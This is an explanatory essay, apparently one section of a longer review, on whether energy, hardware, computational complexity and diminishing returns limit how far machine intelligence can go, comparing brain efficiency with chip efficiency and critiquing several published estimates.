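### What neurons spend on a bit

Researchers estimate that the energy neurons use to handle information is far above the Landauer limit. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues compared the energy used by cells in blowfly eyes with the information they carried. Some of these cells used about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or 17 million times the Landauer limit. Across the cells and synapses they considered, the energy used per bit was between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times what they took to be the thermodynamic minimum.

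The human cortex seems to be no more energy-efficient. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that it uses only about 0.1 watts for computing, in which neurons combine their inputs and determine when to fire, and about 3.5 watts for sending the results to other neurons. They also found that a neuron's computing uses about 10⁸ times the minimum possible energy.

Levy and Calvert's audit supports Cannell on one point, because it suggests that the brain uses much more energy to move information than to process it. The 3.5 watts is also only a few times his minimum of up to 1 watt for wiring. So the brain's energy use can be close to the minimum for leaky, ion-driven wires and still be millions of times the Landauer limit.

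By Cannell's own figures, most of the energy goes to moving ions across membranes. When 100,000 ions cross a membrane with a voltage of about 70 millivolts, they release around 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is nearly 400,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but the crossing carries only a few bits of information.

### Is the brain 79% efficient?

Ma and Guo reach a very different result. They calculate that the Landauer limit for the brain's activity is 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so they estimate that it is 79% efficient (2.37 ÷ 3).

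This estimate differs from the others almost entirely in how many bits it assumes the brain erases. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second and erases one bit in each, the limit is only 10¹⁵ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ watts, or 3 microwatts. A limit of 2.37 watts implies about 8 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

| What counts as an erasure | Bits per second | Minimum power | Share of 3 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
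| One bit per synaptic event | 10¹⁵ | 3 microwatts | 0.0001% |
| Five bits per synaptic event | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 15 microwatts | 0.0005% |
| Ma and Guo's count | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 watts | 79% |

Ma and Guo's figure would require each synaptic event to erase about 800,000 bits. Divided among 86 billion neurons, the figure comes to more than 9 billion bits per second for each neuron, whereas Carlsmith roughly estimates that a neuron receives between 10,000 and 100,000 bits per second.

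Ma and Guo get their numbers from a model they call a neural sphere, in which simulated neurons are spread over the surface of a ball so that their connections use as little energy as possible. In small groups whose neurons all excite one another, Ma and Guo found firing patterns that repeat after a fairly long time. The starting conditions determine which pattern appears, so Ma and Guo treat each pattern as a stored piece of information. They extrapolate from these groups to the whole brain. When new input replaces one pattern with another, they count the old one as erased.

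This counts the patterns an ideal model could have, which may be vastly more than a brain can use. The number depends on how finely one measures the timing of the starting spikes, and Ma and Guo acknowledge that it is infinite in theory. In real neurons, noise can shift a spike by milliseconds, which would make patterns with smaller timing differences hard to tell apart.

The conversion to watts seems to rest on an even weaker assumption. Ma and Guo's 2.37 watts is exactly the power needed, at body temperature, to erase 128 bits per operation at their estimated 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Two double-precision numbers take up 128 bits, so the calculation apparently treats the brain as a digital machine that erases two such numbers with every operation. Yet Ma and Guo say that the neural sphere is not well suited to floating-point operations. With their other estimate of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same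 conversion gives 0.65 watts and an efficiency of 22%.

Ma and Guo take the closeness of 2.37 and 3 watts as support for their model. This support is weak because two of their methods give such different efficiencies, and because a count only a third higher would have put the brain's energy use below the Landauer limit.

The 3-watt figure also fits poorly with the firing rate in the model. The neurons in Ma and Guo's example, a sphere of ten neurons, fire 167 times per second on average. Ma and Guo take the 3 watts from Lennie's study, which found that the cortex has enough energy for about one spike per neuron every six seconds.

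## Could energy and hardware stop AI short of general intelligence?

Even if physics permits a machine that does the brain's work on a thousandth of the brain's power, engineers are limited to the chips they can build and the electricity they can buy. They reach these limits long before the Landauer limit. Whether these limits could prevent general intelligence depends on how much more power a machine needs than a brain.

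If a machine with human-level general intelligence drew 1 kilowatt, 50 times the brain's 20 watts, it would use 8,760 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous running. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $700, far less than a year's salary.

| Power | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 50 | $700 |
| 100 kilowatts | 5,000 | $70,000 |
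| 1 gigawatt | 50 million | $700 million |
| 1,200 gigawatts (US generating capacity in 2022) | 60 billion | $840 billion |

If a machine used 5,000 times as much power as the brain, its electricity would cost about as much as a good salary, and employers might prefer to hire a person. A machine that used 50 million times as much would need a gigawatt, and Genewein and colleagues note that companies are already investing in AI infrastructure of that size. So general AI may be too expensive for most uses if machines are thousands of times less efficient than brains, but they would have to be tens of millions of times less efficient before nobody could run one.

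### More power than a country has

Stiefel and Coggan think the true multiple is far higher. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need with this formula:

power = E × f × G × s

E is the power one brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of brains the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must outdo them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

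Their value for f comes from the Blue Brain Project's simulation of 10 million mouse neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts for the eight hours it needed to simulate one second. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating a second of human thought would take 2.7 gigawatts for eight hours. They conclude that f is 2.7 × 10¹³.

- to outdo all 8 billion people: 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts
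- to outdo one person: 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts

The second figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. The inputs they list give an f of about 7 × 10¹², a quarter of the value they use, but even with the lower f, the machine would need 200 times US capacity.

The trouble with f is that it measures what it takes to simulate brain tissue in detail, which may be far more than it takes to do what the tissue does. Similarly, simulating the electric currents in a pocket calculator takes vastly more computing than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan answer that any machine would have to do as much computing as the brain does, and that the problem would remain even if dropping the biological detail reduced the requirement a thousandfold.

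They don't measure how much computing the brain's abilities require, and Carlsmith's estimates suggest a very different answer. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and one 700-watt chip can run at that speed. With that chip in place of the simulation, f falls to about 58, and a machine that outdid one person by a factor of three would need 2.1 kilowatts. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even that would take a million such chips running at full speed and 700 megawatts, which would be hugely expensive, but a country could afford it.

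The choice of G also matters, because a machine needs to match only one person to have general intelligence. Outdoing all 8 billion people by a factor of three would take 17 terawatts, or 14 times US generating capacity, even if one chip could match one brain. But much of what those brains do is repetition, since each child learns to walk and talk separately, whereas machines can copy what one of them has learned.

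Stiefel and Coggan expect superintelligence to need a different technology, perhaps one built from organic molecules that process information at many scales, as cells do. They do not call it impossible in principle.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Chips spend surprisingly little of their energy on calculation. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides from January 2026 by John Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, includes these figures, which date from 2016:

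| Operation | Energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) |
|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Reading from the nearest on-chip memory (L1 cache) | 10 |
| Reading from the farthest on-chip memory (L3 cache) | 100 |
| Reading from memory outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Fetching a number from outside the chip therefore takes at least 350 times as much energy as multiplying it. This is a serious problem for AI because a large network has more connection weights than a chip can hold. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that moving a brain-sized network's weights 3 centimetres from memory to processor, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $210,000 a year. A brain stores its weights in the synapses that use them, so it has to send only the neurons' signals over such distances,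 which is about 10,000 times less data. Companies save energy by reading each weight once and applying it to many users' requests together, but this works only if many people are using the same model.

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware, bases a case against AGI on this problem. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who expect AGI treat computing as abstract and forget that it is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they improve the efficiency of moving data much less. He says a manufacturer could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but the memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough.

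Hennessy's figures for Google's AI chips support him on this. From the second generation to the seventh, peak speed rose 50-fold, but the rate at which the chip can read its main memory rose only 12-fold.

### How much better can ordinary chips get?

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at the institute Epoch AI, estimated how much more energy-efficient CMOS chips could become. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They left out leakage, the current that seeps through idle transistors, because newer designs have made it very small.

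The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length and on the voltage:

energy = capacitance per metre × length × voltage²

The capacitance of a metre of wire, which is the charge it stores per volt, has hardly changed since 2007. Today's chips have roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Charging it to 0.2 volts would take about a twelfth as much energy. But engineers can't keep lowering the voltage, because transistors then switch more slowly, leak more energy per operation and eventually make too many errors.

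Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, then repeatedly combined values drawn at random from those ranges. Their central estimate was that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time. One standard deviation around that estimate is a factor of five either way, so gains of 40 times and 1,000 times are both quite possible. They report that the efficiency of AI chips had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

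A 200-fold gain would cut the 700-watt chip's power to 3.5 watts at the same speed, less than a fifth of what a brain uses. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires around the arithmetic units, not the long ones that lead to memory.

### Have the useful gains already ended?

Dettmers is much more pessimistic. He says AI chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that can be added only once. For example, storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 saves a lot of energy, but nobody can keep halving the number of bits. He expected companies to run out of ways to improve the connections between chips in 2026 or 2027, leaving AI developers to pay exponentially more for each further improvement.

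He is right that lower precision is a one-off gain, but the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate doesn't depend on it, because their estimate is for numbers of the same precision. Hennessy's view is between the two. He thinks specialised AI chips have already delivered most of the easy gains, and that speed per watt is growing more slowly than speed, but he sees stacked memory, new chip designs and new algorithms as sources of further gains.

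Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level programs for AI chips. Fu points out that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and that running a trained model often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they didn't yet reflect the newest hardware. Together AI sells computing for AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures on idle capacity don't depend on its forecast.

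If training runs used 60% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity instead of 20%, the same chips would do three times as much computation. This gain is also available only once, and part of it may be impossible to achieve because chips often sit idle waiting for data.

Better algorithms are a stronger reply to Dettmers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. If that continued for six years with no improvement in chips, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.4 million. The trend does not depend on better chips, though it could slow.

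Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini models might mark a plateau in AI progress. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 are good evidence against a plateau, but not against his claims about chips.

Some of the disagreement comes from his definition of AGI, which includes economically useful physical work. He agrees that AI is useful. When he and Fu debated on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both recommended AI agents to people who know how to direct them.

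He also argues from biology that human brains cannot grow any larger, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support both her own brain and a bigger one in the womb. Even if this is true, the limit comes from human digestion, whereas a data centre can draw more power from the grid.

### Reversible, neuromorphic and optical chips

Leading AI systems still run on conventional chips in 2026, and Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only such chips. Other designs could in principle go further.

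Reversible chips recover most of the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat, but they have to run slowly to do so. The price of hardware makes this unattractive. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Suppose a reversible chip had the same price, ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation:

- one ordinary chip: $30,000 + $3,000 = $33,000
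- ten reversible chips doing the same work: $300,000 + $300 = $300,300

The reversible chips would be the better buy only if each chip cost less than $300. Reversible computing may therefore not make economic sense until chips are very cheap or electricity is very expensive, even if engineers work out how to build it.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it and update only the artificial neurons that are active. This reduces the movement of data, which uses the most energy in AI. Stiefel and Coggan think these chips should borrow more from the brain's biology than today's designs do.

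Light can carry data over long distances with little loss, and Google's fourth-generation AI chips already use optical connections. According to *Brain Efficiency*, light is less practical inside a chip because its wavelength is about 1,000 times too large. Stiefel and Coggan point out that optical links don't make the arithmetic itself more efficient.

### Does intelligence have a minimum energy cost?

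Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive the energy cost of intelligence from physics instead of from particular chips. Intelligence here is a score on a fixed list of tasks, a simplified version of the Legg-Hutter score. The main argument has four steps:

1. Erasing N bits releases at least N × kT ln 2 of heat.
2. Real hardware releases F times that much.
3. An agent's intelligence score is at most α × N, where α is the most intelligence that one erased bit can yield.
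4. So if the tasks take time τ, the power needed for each unit of intelligence is at least F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

Nobody knows α, so the formula cannot give a figure in watts, but we can calculate how many erasures would make the bound matter. A perfect machine at room temperature that had to erase 10²¹ bits per second would need only about 3 watts. For the minimum to reach 1 kilowatt, intelligence would have to require 3.5 × 10²³ erasures per second, about 50 times as many as the brain's entire energy supply could power.

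Step 3 is the doubtful one. Perrier argues that an agent making plans has to merge possible futures and overwrite its memory, which destroys information. Conventional computers work this way, but a reversible computer would not have to. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and erasure is an assumption that may not hold generally.

Perrier also argues that adapting to new tasks itself takes energy, so general systems may need more energy than specialised ones. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) separates the energy a system uses while adapting from the energy it uses afterwards, since the two stages may run on different hardware.

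### Training is the larger bill

The same separation matters for the machine that ran on $700 of electricity a year, because that figure leaves out its training. Suppose a company trained it on 100,000 chips of 700 watts each for 100 days:

- power: 100,000 × 0.7 kilowatts = 70 megawatts
- energy: 70,000 kilowatts × 2,400 hours = 168 million kilowatt-hours
- cost at 8 cents: about $13 million

If a human brain draws 20 watts throughout its first 20 years, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, so this training run would take 48,000 times as much energy. But the company has to train the machine only once. If it makes a million copies, the training energy comes to 168 kilowatt-hours per copy, slightly less than a brain uses in a year. The electricity would also cost much less than the chips. If each chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, using the chips for 100 days costs about $160 million.

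Energy is a more serious obstacle to the growth of training. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year for a decade. Hennessy notes that this is about twice as fast as chips improve, so companies have had to use more chips and train for longer. If chip efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years and training runs stay the same length, the power they need will roughly triple each year. At that rate, the power needed for a single training run would grow from 70 megawatts to the entire generating capacity of the United States in about nine years.

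The growth will have to slow well before then. Energy could therefore delay general AI by many years if reaching general AI requires training runs thousands of times larger, but energy would be a much weaker obstacle if better algorithms can replace most of that growth.

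## How far above human ability do the limits lie?

Even if companies can find enough power and chips for a machine to match a human, it might be able to go only a little further. The brain is a poor guide to how far machines can go, because some of its limits come from being living tissue that an animal has to feed and carry.

### Why brains don't keep growing

A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, and the body must supply the brain with energy. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. In newborns, it uses 65%. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes our ancestors could support such large brains only because they learned to cook, which lets people get more energy from the same food.

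Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. They travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, and thicker axons carry them faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so each axon would have to be four times as wide.

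- volume of the brain: 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large
- volume of each axon: 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times as large

The axons would take up four times their old share of the brain, even if the brain had gained no neurons. The brains of larger species are a compromise, in which each neuron connects to a smaller proportion of the others, signals take longer to arrive, and wiring fills more of the space.

Smaller neurons would reduce the distances, but they are less reliable. Neurons fire by opening ion channels, tiny gates in the cell membrane that heat can also open by accident. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that when an axon is about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one accidental opening can set off a false signal. Laughlin thinks axons in the cortex are already close to this limit.

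The size of the birth canal, the energy available from food and the noise in ion channels limit human brains but not machines. Transistors have a similar problem with noise, but at a much smaller size, below about 10 nanometres, where a single stray atom can change how they behave. Engineers can also switch to a new design, which evolution can't do because it has to modify the old one. Signal delay limits machines too, but electronic signals are so much faster than nerve signals that the delay matters only in machines much larger than a brain.

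### How much faster could a machine think?

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their fastest signals travel at about 100 metres per second. Chips run at about a billion cycles per second, and their signals travel at about half the speed of light. Chips are therefore roughly a million times faster on both measures. If a machine could use this full speed advantage, it would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds.

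In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that heat and memory prevent a machine designed like the brain from running far faster than the brain does. He thinks the brain already uses nearly as little energy per operation as it can, so a machine with the same design would need a thousand times the power to run a thousand times faster. It would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 cycles per second, 10 kilowatts at a million cycles, and 10 megawatts at a billion. A brain-sized object giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

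Fast chips also depend on keeping a small amount of data very close to the circuits that use it. Cannell estimates that a leading chip in 2021 could do enough operations to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once, each at the brain's speed.

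The argument about heat is the weaker of the two. It relies on Cannell's minimum energy, which applies only to machines that throw away the energy of every signal, and it assumes that the machine is as small as a brain. Ten megawatts is modest for a data centre. A signal at half the speed of light would cross a 15-metre building in 100 nanoseconds. The brain's fastest signals take about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres, 10,000 times as long.

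The memory limit is harder to overcome. If the 1,000 chips worked together on a single copy, they could run it at most 1,000 times faster than a brain, and exchanging data would slow them down. So Cannell gives good reasons to doubt a million-fold speedup on ordinary chips, but his figures still allow a large advantage. Even at 100 times human speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in under four days.

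Signal delay becomes important in very large machines. At half the speed of light, a signal travels 150 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that wide could send signals across itself about as quickly as a brain does. Light takes 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, during which a chip completes about 43 million cycles. The parts of a planet-sized machine would have to do most of their work separately, more like the members of an organisation than the regions of one brain.

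### What ten billion times more computing would buy

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence. Three come from physics, complexity theory and logic. The other three are the need to run many experiments in real time, the time and energy it takes to move and build things, and the impossibility of observing or controlling the world perfectly. They admit that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate.

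The effect of a complexity limit depends on the problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰.

| How the cost grows with the size of the problem, n | Largest problem that 10¹⁰ times the compute can solve |
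|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 10 billion times larger |
| In proportion to n² | 100,000 times larger |
| In proportion to n³ | About 2,150 times larger |
| Doubles with each added element | 33 elements larger |

In the last case, a host who could check every possible guest list for 60 people would be able to do so for 93, because 2³³ is about 10¹⁰.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results limit intelligence much less than they seem to, because people rarely need a perfect answer in the hardest case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 locations. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

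Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. No machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large to search, but chess programs still play extremely well. A useful negative result would have to show that a problem is hard even to approximate. Theorists know much less about this kind of hardness, and for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find one and run it.

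A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* replies that computational complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate the answer in an average case. That is the right measure, but nobody knows its value for a task such as curing ageing.

### Forecasts and experiments

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast can be useful:

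T = (1/λ) × ln(δ ÷ Cε)

Here ε is the error in the first measurement, δ is the largest error the user will accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant, equal to 1 in the following example.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, the first temperature reading is off by 0.1°C, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts five days. A reading a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A useful daily forecast for a year ahead would need readings about 10¹⁰⁸ times more accurate.

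A more intelligent forecaster could correct errors in its model, but it couldn't change how fast the weather magnifies measurement errors. It might not need to, because many quantities, such as the average temperature in July, are much easier to predict than the weather on one day. A machine could also control a system instead of predicting it, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a forecast. This requires enough power over the system, which is different from intelligence.

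*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that more computing greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but that no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances. The paper draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that, because of such uncertainty, AI may not do much better than human experts at many practical tasks. This argument is convincing for single events but less convincing as a general limit, because small improvements in prediction can be valuable. An insurer that cannot tell which drivers will crash can still profit from estimating their risks slightly better than its rivals.

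Experiments limit how much a machine gains from thinking quickly. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for results from cells, animals and patients. A machine that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about two days, but the four years of waiting would remain. Better ideas could reduce the number of experiments, and laboratories could run more of them at once, but a direct test of whether a treatment still works after ten years would still take ten years.

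The same delay would affect AI systems that design their own successors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that ability could grow without limit by some finite date only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrank rapidly towards zero. If every round took at least a month, ability could still become enormous, but it would remain finite at any given date, however large each improvement was.

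### Diminishing returns

The best evidence for a nearby ceiling is that progress takes more and more computing. According to Genewein and colleagues, the performance of AI models often follows approximate power laws. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to compute^(−0.05). Ten times the compute then lowers the error by 11%, and 10¹⁰ times the compute lowers it by 68%. Giving a trained model more computing time per question also helps, but Genewein and colleagues report that the gains level off fairly quickly in today's models.

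A lower prediction error is not the same as greater ability, however, and a small advantage can decide a contest. Branwen compares chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

Ramez Naam used diminishing returns to argue against a runaway increase in intelligence. His example assumes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could do twice their work, but the mind it produced would be only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the designers. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence.

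Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself without losing anything, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing. The second reply matters more, because copying alone would not produce a more intelligent mind. If the work designers could do grew tenfold each year, the intelligence they could produce would grow about 3.2-fold (√10) each year, even if the work needed rises with the square of intelligence, as Naam assumes.

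Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests a different kind of limit, which he calls the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a current model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as it is now, but with only the science known before Newton. That seems right, but no one at that time could have done so either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and experiments, so the example shows that science needs evidence from the world, which an AI could also collect.

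### Why the ceiling could be far away

A slowdown in progress may only mean that one technology is reaching its limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, and then aircraft with better engines replaced them. But replacements don't always arrive, and the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour when nobody had enough reason to build something faster.

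Rapid progress doesn't reveal the height of a ceiling either. In the standard formula for growth that levels off, which Ord gives in another form, ability A grows each year at a rate of

k × (1 − A/K)

where k is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. Suppose A has risen from near 0 to 10. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth has slowed to 99% of its initial rate, and with a ceiling of a million, to 99.999%. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell these apart.

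Machines could also outperform people by working in larger numbers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep chips improving at the same pace. Training that many people takes years. If AI systems could do the work, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months at roughly the same cost, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

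How much a group gains from more members depends on how different they are. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If 101 members judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the members are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Copies can still divide up a large job, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more intelligent a group of similar AI systems can be than a single member.

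### Physical room and useful room

Physics determines how long signals take to cross a large machine and how long many experiments take. It also limits the amount of computing, though very loosely. By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could do about 10²¹ times as many operations per second as a current AI chip.

What a machine could achieve with 10²¹ times the computing depends on how ability grows with computing. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, the machine gains that amount 21 times. If ability grows with the square root of computing, it becomes about 30 billion times greater. We can't use the ideal agent AIXI to find out which is closer to the truth, because no computer can run it.

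Predictions of a plateau just above human level and predictions of an intelligence explosion both depend on this relationship. Researchers can measure it on today's tests, but it may change at higher levels of ability. It will also become harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues point out that once machines outperform people at a task, testers can no longer judge the machines' answers against human ones.
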